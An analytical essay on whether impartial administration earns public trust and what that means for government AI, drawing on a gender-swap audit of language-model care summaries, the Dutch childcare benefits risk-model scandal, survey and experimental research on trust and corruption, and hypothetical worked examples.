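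A harder problem is that a person's statistical score is based on the record of others. If people with a woman's profile made mistakes in 30% of past cases, that figure may be accurate and useful, but it describes those people. Any prediction works this way, including an inspector's hunch. What officials do with the score probably matters most. The final decision can still be impartial if the score only determines whose file an official reads first, and the official then applies the legal criteria to her own circumstances. But if the score delays her money or counts as evidence of fraud, she is treated worse because of what other people did.

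The record may also reflect whom the agency chose to check. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each make mistakes in 10% of cases, and officials check 400 people in one group and 100 in the other. They will find about 40 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. A model trained on mistakes found per applicant would rate the first group four times as risky, although both groups make mistakes at the same rate. Counting mistakes per check would avoid this problem in this simple case.

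### Changing only the name

Nobody can list the facts a language model uses, because it takes in the whole text. An auditor can instead change one detail that should be irrelevant and see whether the answer changes.

Sam Rickman tested language models for gender bias using real care records in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). He took the case notes of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. He then had language models summarise both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries, and compared their tone, themes and word choice.

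Llama 3, a model from Meta, showed no differences by gender on any of his measures. Google's Gemma showed the largest differences of the models he tested. Its summaries described men's health problems more often and more directly, using words such as "disabled" and "complex", and tended to play down women's needs. In one pair of summaries based on identical notes, Gemma described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations.

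Councils use summaries like these to help decide who gets care, so a difference in the summaries could affect what people receive, but Rickman did not observe those decisions. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better or worse. The two models differed so much on the same task that an agency can't infer from a test of another model that its own is impartial.

Auditors can test wording the same way, for example by comparing a fluent application with a clumsy one that states the same facts. They need to run each version many times, because a language model can answer the same text differently. Suppose it approves an application 90 times out of 100 under one name and 80 times under another. The 10-point gap is only about twice its standard error of 5 points, so auditors would do well to run more trials before drawing a conclusion. Swapping names also cannot rule out bias based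 on other details in the file that may reveal a person's background.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch government has paid part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. The tax office's benefits department pays in advance and works out the correct amount later, so an innocent mistake can leave a family with a large debt. From 2011, politicians pushed the department to concentrate on fraud. They pushed harder after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

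Enforcement was severe. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own share was enough for the tax office to take back everything it had paid. If it had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it also automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, and they could no longer repay in instalments. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that some parents went to court, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the tax office's position.

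The department began using its risk model in 2013. The fullest account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and used several dozen indicators to give each new application a score from 0 to 1. An employee said the 100 highest-scoring applications each month went to officials for checking. The department's director said the aim was to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments later.

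One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Nationality is relevant under the law because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It treated not being Dutch as a sign that an application might be wrong, which the law did not do. The authority found that the department could have used less intrusive data and had no objective justification for the distinction. The tax office said it had used the indicator since 2013, and the surviving documents confirm its use from March 2016. The department dropped the indicator in October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

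The model counted anyone with Dutch citizenship as Dutch, so it did not select directly for dual nationality, although some accounts suggest it did. Other indicators could still have singled out dual nationals. The department also stored second nationalities unlawfully. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that over 1.4 million people were still registered this way in May 2018.

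The officials who received the high-scoring applications could not see the reasons for the scores. They could withhold a payment and ask for more documents. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer, according to Amnesty International, and an official could label them fraudsters even for a small mistake.

Officials also used nationality independently of the model. In July 2013 the department requested a monthly count of applicants by nationality to spot unusual activity, and in two fraud investigations it pulled the records of every applicant of a particular nationality. The tax office as a whole kept a blacklist of about a quarter of a million possible fraudsters, some listed because of an anonymous tip, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports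 that an internal investigation found managers had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk.

Nobody knows exactly how many families this harmed. The OECD puts the number at 26,000, but by June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward. Many had fallen into debt, and some had lost their homes.

The National Ombudsman called the department's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017. In 2020 the data protection authority found three unlawful uses of nationality and judged two of them, the indicator in the model and the searches for organised fraud, to be discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that December that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million over the childcare cases and €3.7 million over the blacklist, according to DutchNews' *Tax office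 fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

In July 2017 the tax office told the authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. In April 2019 the department's director conceded that this had been wrong or incomplete.

### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared how often different parts of the system picked out people of foreign and Dutch descent. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, published the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 5 means the odds of being picked out were five times as high for people of foreign descent.

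| Process | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Separate rule for large allowances | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Team investigating organised fraud | 16.10 | ended |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Blacklist (less certain) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The Institute thought this enough to presume indirect discrimination, so the tax office must prove otherwise in each case. The ratios don't show how much the nationality indicator contributed, because the groups may also have differed on other indicators or in how often they made mistakes. The rule for large allowances may have acted as a stand-in for ethnicity, because poorer families received more money and, as Amnesty International notes, often belonged to an ethnic minority.

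The most lopsided process was an investigation team made up of officials, so removing the model would have left much of the partiality in place. The model may also have selected only a minority of the victims. If officials really checked 100 of its cases a month, they checked about 7,200 from 2013 to 2018, far fewer than the 42,000 parents who came forward. The comparison is rough because the tax office also said that officials checked, in principle, every score above 0.8, which could have meant more cases.

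The model influenced which families came under suspicion, but the law and its enforcement largely determined how severe the consequences were. If the department had replaced the model with a lottery, different families would have come under suspicion, with fewer immigrants among them, but a missing signature would still have cost a family its whole allowance. If it had kept the model under a milder law, immigrants would still have faced discrimination through more checks and delays, but a family that had received €200 too much would have repaid only €200.

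Enforcement was not impartial either. The tax office inferred gross negligence from the size of the debt, although gross negligence is a judgement about how a person behaved. The office also had a stake in the outcome, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of pursuing them. Officials in that position come close to being a party to the case, which Rothstein and Teorell's standard forbids.

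Taking back a family's whole allowance over a missing signature could pass a test of impartiality if the law required it and everyone was treated the same way. For years the tax office and the highest administrative court read the law as requiring this, and the court restored proportionality only after 2018. A perfectly impartial algorithm would have applied the same rule to every family it could identify.

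### Why people who think AI impartial still choose humans

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, ran three online experiments on whether people see AI as impartial and whether that makes them want it. In the first, 118 people imagined applying for a job at two companies, one where a manager would decide and one where an AI would. They rated which procedure would be more impartial on a scale from −10 (the manager) to +10 (the AI). On average they rated the AI as more impartial (4.18), but 77% would rather have had the manager decide.

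They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job, and one said a machine would not take their charm into account. This makes the preference less puzzling, because an applicant who hopes to win somebody over has little reason to want an impartial judge.

In the second experiment, 369 people chose between an AI that ignored characteristics such as race and gender and a human who was biased about them. The decisions concerned jobs, layoffs, loans and university places. 63% of participants chose the human when the bias favoured them, but only 19% did when it went against them. When they knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the AI.

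The third study only hinted at bias. Its 318 participants imagined that others in their profession either respected them or looked down on them, and then chose between a human and an AI interviewer. Among those who imagined being respected, 19% chose the AI, compared with 41% of those who imagined being looked down on, so most of the second group still preferred a human.

None of these decisions came from a government. Participants in the second experiment were also told that the AI was impartial and asked what they would choose if they wanted to get the job or the loan, so their answers measured self-interest more than a preference for fairness. Participants in the first learned nothing about how well the program worked, so their belief that it would be more impartial was about AI in general. The same belief about the Dutch childcare model would have been badly mistaken.

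Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans to choose between human and AI reviewers of welfare applications, varying details such as the official's race and gender. Participants expected the AI to be more efficient but less able to apply equity. They generally preferred a Black woman with several years of training, especially if they were Black themselves. But when no Black official was available, Black participants had no clear preference between the AI and an official of another race. People's willingness to choose an AI administrator seems to depend partly on which officials they would otherwise deal with.

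## Does impartiality or democracy predict trust?

People might trust a government because they helped elect it, or because its offices treat them properly. Researchers who study the quality of government claim that impartial administration predicts trust and legitimacy better than electoral representation does. Legitimacy here means that people accept a government's right to make decisions for them, including decisions they dislike. If the claim is right, a government might win trust by automating its offices well, whatever people think of its politicians.

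Plenty of evidence links impartial officials to higher trust, but much less of it shows that impartiality matters more than representation, because many studies don't compare the two.

### Rothstein's case for administration

Rothstein (2008) argues in *Creating Political Legitimacy* that governments gain and lose legitimacy mainly on the output side, through how they treat people, rather than through elections. One vote almost never decides an election, and many people don't vote, but someone suffers serious harm if the police won't protect her because of her ethnic group, or if her children are treated worse at school because of it. Boräng, Nistotskaya and Xezonakis (2017) add in *The quality of government determinants of support for democracy* that people deal with the public administration far more often than they vote.

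Rothstein first cites twenty annual surveys in which Swedes had more confidence in institutions with appointed leaders, such as the courts, the police and the universities, than in parliament, parties and city councils. Swedes also didn't trust politics more when their representatives shared their opinions. The gap between courts and parties is weak evidence, though. Parties oppose one another, so a conservative has a reason to distrust the Social Democrats that doesn't apply to a hospital. People may also trust the courts partly because an elected parliament funds them and doesn't interfere with them.

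Rothstein's main case is Croatia, where Serbs made up about 11% of the population when the country moved towards independence in 1990. They were going to lose every national election, but their most important leader, Jovan Rašković, told a crowd of 10,000 that Serbs respected the Croats' right to a state and wanted only autonomy, with their own schools and newspapers. The newly elected nationalist government then dismissed Serbs from the police, the courts and the schools. It introduced a certificate of Croatian origin, which people needed to get a passport, a pension or medical cover. In some mixed communities, the police failed to protect Serbs from attacks. Moderate leaders lost their following and war broke out. Rothstein concludes that the Serbs could accept being a permanent minority, but not a state that discriminated against them.

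The Croatian case doesn't separate the two sides of politics as neatly as Rothstein suggests. The government also rewrote the constitution so that Serbs were no longer one of the republic's founding nations, which reduced their political standing. An elected majority backed the dismissals too. And if the law requires a certificate of Croatian origin, an official who asks everybody for it is impartial by Rothstein's own definition, because the law specified that requirement beforehand. Much of the injustice was therefore in the rules. Rothstein calls elections indispensable to a legitimate system and denies only that they can be its main basis.

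### Tests that leave elections out

*The Impact of Quality of Government as Impartiality* (Teorell 2009) used a web poll of public administration scholars to rate the impartiality of government in 52 countries. Countries with more impartial institutions had higher institutional trust, stronger economic growth and happier people. The links with social capital, which includes social trust, and with the absence of civil war were less robust. Impartiality predicted most of these outcomes about as well as the World Bank's governance indicators did. This comparison doesn't show whether either measure predicts trust better than representation does.

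*Institutional quality, corruption, and impartiality* (Van de Walle and Migchelbrink, 2020) is the largest study of trust in public administration itself. It combines five European surveys from 2016 to 2018, in which 129,773 people in 173 regions said whether they tended to trust their country's public administration. The researchers examined whether trust was associated with the quality of a region's services, their impartiality or the absence of corruption. All the regional ratings came from a separate survey of other residents. This avoids a common flaw in such research, in which a cheerful person may rate both trust and fairness highly in the same questionnaire.

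Process mattered more for trust than service quality, and the absence of corruption was the strongest predictor. Representation was not one of the three main predictors. But the regional ratings still reflect residents' beliefs, so the study links trust to a region's reputation for clean and fair administration, which may differ from how its offices operate.

*Dissecting the causal chain from quality of government to political support* (2017) instead found impartiality to be the most consistent predictor of political support. It used the 2012 European Social Survey to compare impartiality with the rule of law, the professionalism of officials and corruption. The disagreement with Van de Walle and Migchelbrink is smaller than it looks, since an official who takes a bribe is also being partial. As in their study, all the factors compared were on the output side of government.

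### Tests that compare the two

Dahlberg and Holmberg (2014) compared representation and administration as predictors of people's satisfaction with the way democracy works in their country. For representation, they measured features of the electoral system and how closely voters and their representatives agreed ideologically. For administration, they measured how effective, professional and impartial government institutions were. Government effectiveness mattered more for satisfaction than ideological agreement did.

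The answers came from election surveys, so every country in the comparison held elections. The study could therefore compare countries with better and worse representation, but not countries with and without elections. A factor that hardly varies between countries can't explain much of the variation in satisfaction, even if its effect is large. Suppose satisfaction rises by 2 points for each step up a scale of representation, and by 1 point for each step up a scale of administrative quality. Suppose also that the two are unrelated, and that countries have a standard deviation of one step in representation and three steps in administration. Representation then contributes (2 × 1)² = 4 units of variance and administration contributes (1 × 3)² = 9. Administration would account for 69% of the explained variance, although a one-step improvement in representation would raise satisfaction twice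 as much as a one-step improvement in administration.

The same two researchers reached a different result with Jonas Linde. Dahlberg, Linde and Holmberg (2013), in *Dissatisfied Democrats*, studied people who support democracy in principle but are unhappy with how it works. Both the input and output sides of politics helped explain who these people were, but the input side mattered somewhat more, particularly in established democracies. The published version, *Democratic Discontent in Old and New Democracies* (2015), also reports that the balance depends on how settled a country's institutions are. According to the University of Bergen's summary, *Why democratic discontent?*, representation matters most in old democracies and government performance in new ones.

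Other evidence also favours the input side. Democratic Audit's *The Danish effect* (2016) reports that European citizens become less satisfied with democracy as their government's policies move away from their views.

The most direct comparison with democracy is *Public administration and citizen satisfaction with democracy*, which covers 35 countries. It finds that the quality of a country's administration is related to satisfaction with democracy about as strongly as its level of democracy is. Among individuals, opinion of the administration predicted satisfaction better than political trust or views on whether elections were fair. But people's opinions about public bodies tend to go together. Van de Walle's *Perceptions of corruption as distrust* analysed a 2003 survey in Flanders and found that people's views on corruption largely reflected political alienation and their general attitude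 to government. He thought it difficult to separate cause from effect.

### Satisfaction, trust and what causes what

Satisfaction with democracy is a poor substitute for trust in an office. Dahlberg and Holmberg (2014), in *The Importance of Institutional Trust for Regime Support*, compared it with trust in 16 institutions across 34 countries. Satisfaction correlated at 0.56 with trust in political parties, 0.52 with trust in parliament and 0.51 with trust in the justice system, but only 0.39 with trust in the civil service. People who say they are satisfied with democracy therefore seem to be thinking at least as much about the people they elect as about officials.

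The ranking is uncertain because, with 34 countries, each of these correlations has a standard error of about 0.12 to 0.15, so chance could easily produce the gap between parties and the civil service. Dahlberg and Holmberg also distrust the question about the civil service because its Swedish version used a term that Swedes don't apply to public administration.

A deeper problem is that countries differ in many ways at once. Denmark has impartial offices and trusting citizens, but it is also rich, equal and peaceful. Following the same countries over time removes the effect of whatever stays constant about each one, and Claassen and Magalhães (2021) did this for three kinds of government performance: economic growth, health care and the control of violent crime. Satisfaction with democracy moved with the economy. This supports the idea that results matter, but it doesn't test whether impartiality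 does. It also means satisfaction can rise in a boom while the benefits office gets no fairer.

Boräng and colleagues found in several waves of the World Values Survey that more people supported democracy as an ideal where the bureaucracy was better, and that this link was stronger in younger democracies. People's judgement of how democracy performs is closer to trust, and good bureaucracy made a clear difference to it only in the youngest democracies.

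Trust may improve administration as well as result from it. People who trust an office are more likely to give it honest information, which helps the office decide more cases correctly. Hussain and Ritzen (2023) call this a "virtuous loop" in the title of their study of OECD countries. If the loop exists, a simple correlation exaggerates how much trust an office would gain by becoming impartial.

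Citizens may consider officials unfair even where experts rate them as impartial. The Nordic countries rank near the top of expert assessments of the rule of law and control of corruption. Yet Erlingsson, Linde and Öhrvall (2014), in *Not so fair after all?*, found that many Nordic citizens considered civil servants unfair, and that this may lower the legitimacy of the political system. Either the experts miss something that ordinary people experience, or people misjudge their officials. Either way, trust seems to depend on how fair people think officials are, which expert ratings indicate only roughly.

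Reporting one average coefficient for everybody can also hide who benefits. It would miss the pattern that Suzuki and Demircioglu found among people with less education and income, who often depend most on public services.

The studies provide good evidence that impartial administration is associated with trust, and reasonable evidence that it contributes to trust. The stronger claim, that impartiality predicts trust better than representation does, is best supported in young democracies and doubtful in long-established ones.

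### High trust without free elections

Many citizens of autocracies report high trust in government, which complicates any test of whether democracy predicts trust. Dolan (2020), in *Trust and Quality of Government in a Polarized Age*, put administration, democracy and personal freedom into one regression on 164 countries. He measured trust as the share of people who told the polling firm Gallup they had confidence in their national government, and administration as the average of eight ratings, including the rule of law, integrity and effectiveness.

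The three factors together explained about a quarter of the variation in trust. Better administration was associated with more trust, while democracy and personal freedom were both associated with less. This pattern appears to match Rothstein's prediction and even go beyond it, but democracy and freedom overlap so much in these data (one explains about 85% of the variance in the other) that their effects are hard to separate in a regression.

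The pattern also differs between groups of countries. Among the 33 most liberal, trust was higher where administration was better and people were freer. Among the 113 that Dolan calls nonliberal, better administration still went with more trust, but more freedom went with less trust, and democracy had no significant effect. Only two parts of administration accounted for the link with trust in this group. One was the quality of regulation, which Dolan thinks mostly reflects a lack of red tape and petty bribes in poorer countries. The other was the rule of law, meaning officials applying laws evenly, whatever the laws are. This fits the argument about impartiality well, though Dolan calls his results preliminary.

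People in poor, authoritarian Burundi report about as much trust as people in Switzerland, which is harder to explain. Some Burundian respondents may be afraid to criticise the government to a stranger.

Researchers can get round this fear with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "I support the government". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60% of people agree with the extra statement, but nobody can tell which people. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick published two such experiments from China in The China Quarterly in 2024. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party, but the estimates from the list experiments were between 50% and 70%. The researchers regard even that as an upper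 limit, since some people may hide their views in a list too.

Self-censorship therefore explains part of the high trust, but probably not all of it. News censorship could explain more, because people who never hear about an unlawful decision have less reason to distrust the office that made it. Dolan's finding that, in nonliberal countries, freedom of speech is associated with lower trust fits both explanations. A trust survey doesn't show whether a government deserves confidence or hides its failures, and an agency that hid its AI's errors would benefit in the same way.

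### From impartial officials to AI

This research suggests a hopeful argument about AI, which runs as follows.

Premise 1: Impartial administration earns trust.

Premise 2: AI can administer impartially.

Premise 3: Citizens can perceive that it does.

Conclusion: AI administration will earn warranted trust.

The first premise is well supported for human officials, whose impartiality usually comes with competence. In the data that Dahlberg and Holmberg used, expert ratings of impartiality correlated at 0.87 with the World Bank's ratings of government effectiveness, so the two share about three quarters of their variance. Studies of countries therefore include few administrations that are impartial but incompetent, and provide little evidence of how people would react to one. Software could easily create such an administration, and claimants have no reason to trust a program just because its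 mistakes affect everyone equally.

The second premise is false for the Dutch childcare model but may be true for other systems, so nobody can settle it for AI in general.

The third premise is the weakest. Impartiality depends on how an office would have treated someone else with the same facts, and a claimant sees only how it treated her. Many Nordic citizens disagree with experts about the impartiality of officials they have dealt with all their lives, so there is little reason to expect people to judge a new risk score correctly. Politics may also distort their view. Meijers, Van Elsas and Sipma point out that people accuse universities of leaning left and link the police with the right, and that researchers know little about how far such perceptions depend on a citizen's own politics. If they do depend on it, an impartial system might look biased to people who voted against the government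 that introduced it. Others may wrongly assume that a system is impartial because it is a machine.

The word "earn" changes meaning within the argument. In the first premise it means that people come to trust impartial offices, but in the conclusion it means that the AI deserves their trust, so the conclusion would not follow even if the premises were true. An impartial service can still be inaccurate or dishonest, and people can trust an accurate one for bad reasons.

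### Why predicting trust does not warrant it

In a hypothetical example, an impartial agency and a biased one each serve 1,000 people. The impartial agency is trusted by 700 of its users and the biased one by 400. Impartiality predicts trust well here, since trust is 30 percentage points higher at the impartial agency. Yet of the 1,100 people who trust their agency, 400, or 36%, trust the biased one.

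Now both agencies introduce a friendlier chatbot, which raises trust by 20 points at each without changing any decisions. Trust rises to 90% at the impartial agency and 60% at the biased one. The difference is still 30 points, so a researcher would find that impartiality has the same effect as before. But of the 1,500 people who now trust an agency, 600, or 40%, trust the biased one.

The chatbot has done some good, because 200 people no longer wrongly distrust the impartial agency. The total number of people who misjudge their agency is still 700, but 200 more people now wrongly trust the agency whose decisions people most need to challenge, and they are less likely to appeal.

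Whether impartiality predicts trust still matters, because trust that was no higher at impartial offices than at biased ones could hardly be calibrated to impartiality. But a regression can't show whether people would notice if their own office became biased. Testing that requires changing what people know about a service and seeing whether their trust changes.

### A British experiment on efficiency and control

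Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) used imaginary services to study government AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They treat it as a problem of delegation. Citizens hand power to a government, which hands some of it to a machine, and at each step the party giving up power may lose control of it. They expected AI to succeed at first because it was efficient, then lose support as people noticed what they had given up.

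The participants were 1,201 people in the United Kingdom, recruited from an online panel. Each read three descriptions of how their country might run a service, one each for tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each service, they saw one of five versions, chosen at random. One described officials doing the work by hand, slowly and with occasional mistakes. Another described a faster and cheaper AI, which in the welfare version also applied the rules consistently and without human bias. The other three repeated the benefits of AI, but each added a serious problem.

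After each description, participants answered questions about trust in government and about control. The control questions asked whether they agreed that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that anonymous forces were deciding matters that affected their lives. Higher scores in the table, on a scale from 1 to 7, mean a stronger sense of lost control.

| Version | What participants read about the service | Loss of control |
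|---|---|---|
| Officials | People do the work, slowly and with some mistakes | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | AI does it faster and more cheaply | 4.50 |
| AI with dependency | The state has lost the experts who could check or replace the AI | 5.43 |
| AI with little chance to contest | Officials approve its decisions without review, and appeals are hard | 5.36 |
| AI that nobody can assess | Nobody knows which criteria it uses | 5.43 |

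When participants read only about benefits, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also felt a greater loss of control. When they also read about one of the problems, trust fell below its level in the version with human officials, and the sense of lost control rose much further. The share of people above the midpoint of the loss-of-control scale rose from 45.4% in the version with officials to 81.6% in the version where the state depended on AI. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

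The small loss of control in the benefits version is the more interesting result for Rothstein's claim. The service had improved on the output side, and in the welfare version had even become less biased, yet people felt they had less say over government. This suggests that they value control for its own sake, not only as a way to get better service. The gain in trust is harder to interpret because no version described officials who worked as fast as the AI. People may have been rewarding speed, and might have trusted equally fast officials just as much.

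The problem versions described specific failures as well as abstract risks. In the tax example, the AI had made systematic errors with the returns of self-employed people, and nobody left in the office had the expertise to find out why. In another version, the AI also carried out the first review of objections, and a citizen had to go to court before a human official would look at her case. The text called the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and this strong language probably accounts for some of the effect. But people who trust a government less after learning that it runs such a service are responding sensibly to evidence.

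From the citizen's side, the fall in trust looks more like calibration than the threat to democratic legitimacy that Wuttke and colleagues describe, though it could be that too. The fall also contrasts with the German experiment on burglary and skin cancer, in which a huge difference in accuracy hardly affected support. One likely reason is that people easily understand what it means if no human will read their objection, while a percentage of predicted burglaries means little to most of them.

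Both experiments used imaginary services, and the British panel was not a random sample of the public. People might react less strongly to a real tax office that had just paid their refund early, and they would seldom get such a full account of its faults. A ministry announcing a new system would be far more likely to publish something like the benefits version. The people whose trust rose after reading that version had learned nothing about whether they could appeal.

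## Corruption, and the appeal of an official that cannot be bribed

People who expect officials to take bribes have a particular reason to prefer a machine, which has no use for money and no relatives to favor. In 2025 Albania gave an AI system the title of minister, with the task of reducing corruption in public purchasing. Whether that should reassure anyone depends on where bribes enter a decision and how well people can judge corruption.

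### Corruption, experience and perception

The anti-corruption group Transparency International defines corruption as the misuse of entrusted power for private gain. In Rothstein and Teorell's terms, it is a breach of impartiality for private gain. A clerk who speeds up a permit because the applicant paid her bases her decision on a fact that the law does not mention. A clerk who delays foreigners' permits out of dislike is just as partial, but he gains nothing, so he is not corrupt. Embezzlement also fits the definition, because an official who steals from a school budget lets his own wishes decide where the money goes.

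The actual level of corruption is how often officials act corruptly. Experience of corruption is how often people encounter it themselves, for example when a doctor asks them for a bribe. *Corruption perception* is how widespread they believe it is.

The three can move separately. If 2% of a town's residents paid a bribe last year and a minister took a bribe for a motorway contract, a survey of residents' experience would record the 2% but not the minister's bribe. A newspaper report on the contract would raise perceived corruption without changing the number of bribes. A wave of prosecutions might make people think corruption was growing while it was shrinking.

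Beliefs about corruption can shift easily, even among people who work in government. Neo (2025), in *Does corruption perception increase public servant corruptibility?*, gave public servants in English-speaking countries information that fitted the stereotype of the corrupt bureaucrat. Across three studies with 1,356 participants, the information strengthened their belief in the stereotype but did not make them behave less honestly.

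Perceptions of corruption can also affect behaviour. Neo cites research by Rose and Peiffer across 76 countries, which found that people who thought their officials were corrupt were more likely to pay bribes. Someone who wrongly believes that everybody pays may offer a bribe to an honest clerk.

### How accurate perceptions are

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Do corruption measures have a perception problem?* (Charron, 2015), which surveyed 85,000 people in 24 European countries. Charron compared the views of people who had encountered corruption with the views of those who had not, and compared both with experts' ratings. The three agreed closely across countries and regions, and outside influences did little to distort perceptions.

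*Perception vs. Experience* (2019) is more pessimistic. Measures of perceived and experienced corruption do not correlate very highly, though they should if people formed their views mainly from their own encounters with bribery.

Part of the disagreement may arise because some comparisons use individual perceptions and others use national averages. Suppose actual corruption varies across countries with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each person's estimate contains a personal error with a standard deviation of 2 points. One person's perception would then correlate with the actual level at 1/√(1 + 4), or about 0.45. Averaging 1,000 people in each country would nearly cancel the personal errors and raise the correlation to more than 0.99, so a national average could track actual corruption closely even if most individuals judged it poorly.

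Averaging survey answers does not remove an error that a whole country shares. In the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022, people rated corruption in their country from 1 (none) to 10 (abundant). The average was 5.6 in both Germany and Tajikistan, and 7.1 in the United Kingdom, yet experts consider Tajikistan far more corrupt than Germany or the United Kingdom. Fear and censorship may lower the Tajik figure, just as they can raise reported trust in autocracies. Tajiks may also have a different idea of what counts as a lot of corruption.

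So perceptions of corruption deserve some weight in Europe, at least when they come from many people. They are much less useful for comparing a free country with a repressive one. Van de Walle's work on Flanders suggested that one person's belief that the benefits office is corrupt may reflect the person more than the office.

### A bribe in the waiting room

Surveys have trouble showing that corruption lowers trust, because distrustful people may also be quicker to suspect corruption. In *Political Corruption and Social Trust*, Eek and Rothstein (2005) avoided this problem by controlling what people saw. They asked 64 Swedish students to imagine being ill in a city in a foreign country they knew nothing about. In the scenario, each student meets a local man who is also ill in the lift to the doctor's surgery. The waiting room is full, and the man tries to jump the queue.

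Every student read all eight versions of the story. Either the man or the doctor took the initiative, a bribe was or was not involved, and the man either went straight in or had to wait. For half of the students, the story was set in a police station instead. After each version, all the students rated their trust in the official, the man and people in the city generally, from 1 to 7.

| What happened | Trust in the official | Trust in people in the city |
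|---|---|---|
| The man jumped the queue with a bribe | 2.28 | 4.17 |
| The man jumped the queue without a bribe | 4.70 | 4.49 |
| A bribe came up, but the man had to wait | 3.94 | 4.55 |
| No bribe came up, and the man had to wait | 4.45 | 4.48 |

A successful bribe lowered trust in the official by 2.4 points compared with queue-jumping without a bribe. Trust in strangers fell by only about 0.3 points, roughly an eighth as much, but the drop is notable because those strangers had done nothing. Trust in doctors or police officers in general moved in the same direction as trust in the one official, though less strongly.

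Trust in strangers did not fall when the official refused a bribe. Students trusted the official most when the official turned down the man's bribe, even more than when nobody mentioned money. Unlike an ordinary day at the surgery, a refusal shows how the official behaves when tempted.

In *Political Corruption and Social Trust*, Rothstein and Eek (2009) added 82 students in Romania, where corruption was more common and social trust was lower. The Romanian students started with less trust in other people, but bribes affected trust in the expected direction in both groups.

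The experiment has two weaknesses. Students who read eight versions in a row could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. Students may also have trusted strangers less because they had just read about an ordinary resident paying a bribe, rather than because they had lost faith in officials.

A later experiment is less open to that second objection. *Inefficiency is worse for cooperation than corruption* (Povitkina, Martinangeli and Jagers, 2026) describes a game that Martinangeli and colleagues introduced in 2024. Players pay into a common fund, and one of them, the administrator, can steal from it. Institutions that made such theft possible made people less willing to trust others in unrelated interactions.

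### Social trust and institutional trust outside the laboratory

The same pattern appears in the World Values Survey, which also asks whether most people can be trusted. In a highly democratic country, about 34% of people who rate corruption at 4 out of 10 trust most people, but only about 14% of those who rate it at 10 do. In a highly autocratic country, the share drops from about 17% to 11%. These figures are a statistical model's predictions for 62 countries, after adjusting for age, gender, education, income and employment.

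Autocracies' lower starting level of social trust does not fully explain the smaller drop there, because the drop is also proportionally smaller. The odds that someone trusts others fall by about 68% in the democratic case and 40% in the autocratic one. Perhaps corruption is more shocking where the state promises equal treatment. Voters may also think worse of their fellow citizens for electing corrupt leaders. The survey did not test either explanation, and it cannot show that perceived corruption causes the distrust.

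Trust in institutions can differ from trust in other people. In *Corruption Exposure, Political Trust, and Immigrants*, Aksoy, Eichengreen and colleagues (2023) used surveys from 38 countries and found that immigrants who had lived with more institutional corruption before they left home trusted the political institutions of their new country more than other immigrants did, and that the difference lasted. They did not have more trust in other people or in international institutions.

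The likely reason is that people judge institutions against the ones they have known. A parliament that seems mediocre to someone from Denmark may look admirable to someone who grew up under a corrupt government. Since the parliament is the same, at least one of them is judging it by a standard that has little to do with its actual quality. People who have had to bribe officials could judge a government AI system in the same way, by how much better it seems than those officials.

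### When waste does more damage than theft

Povitkina and colleagues expected people to mind theft more than incompetence, because theft is deliberate and breaks a moral rule, whereas waste can happen without anyone meaning harm. They tested this in Germany and Romania with a version of the common fund game.

Each player starts with a sum *E*, pays an amount *c* into a shared fund, and receives a fraction α of the fund's total, *C*. The payoff is *E* − *c* + α*C*. With four players and an α of 0.5, each euro paid in returns 50 cents to the payer and €2 to the group as a whole. Everyone is better off if everyone pays, but each player is tempted to keep their own money and benefit from what the others pay in.

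Suppose €10 disappears from the fund before it is shared out. Each player then receives €5 less, whether the administrator stole the money or a badly designed system lost it. Waste is worse for the group as a whole, because it costs the four players €20 in total, while theft costs them €10 because the administrator keeps the stolen €10.

A purely selfish player who is not the administrator should therefore react to theft and waste in the same way, and a player who hates dishonesty should react more strongly to theft. But people paid in much less when they faced inefficiency than when they faced corruption. They may have cared about the group's total loss. They may also have thought that a thief can be removed, while a wasteful system will stay wasteful. Povitkina and colleagues had raised this second possibility before reporting the result.

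The finding should worry a government that hopes to gain public trust by replacing corrupt clerks with software, although paying into a fund is not the same as trusting a public office. Suppose the clerks decide 12% of cases wrongly, 8% because of bribery and 4% through honest mistakes. A program that ends the bribery but gets 15% of cases wrong leaves applicants worse off. If they behave like the players in Germany and Romania, the absence of bribery will do little to make up for the additional errors.

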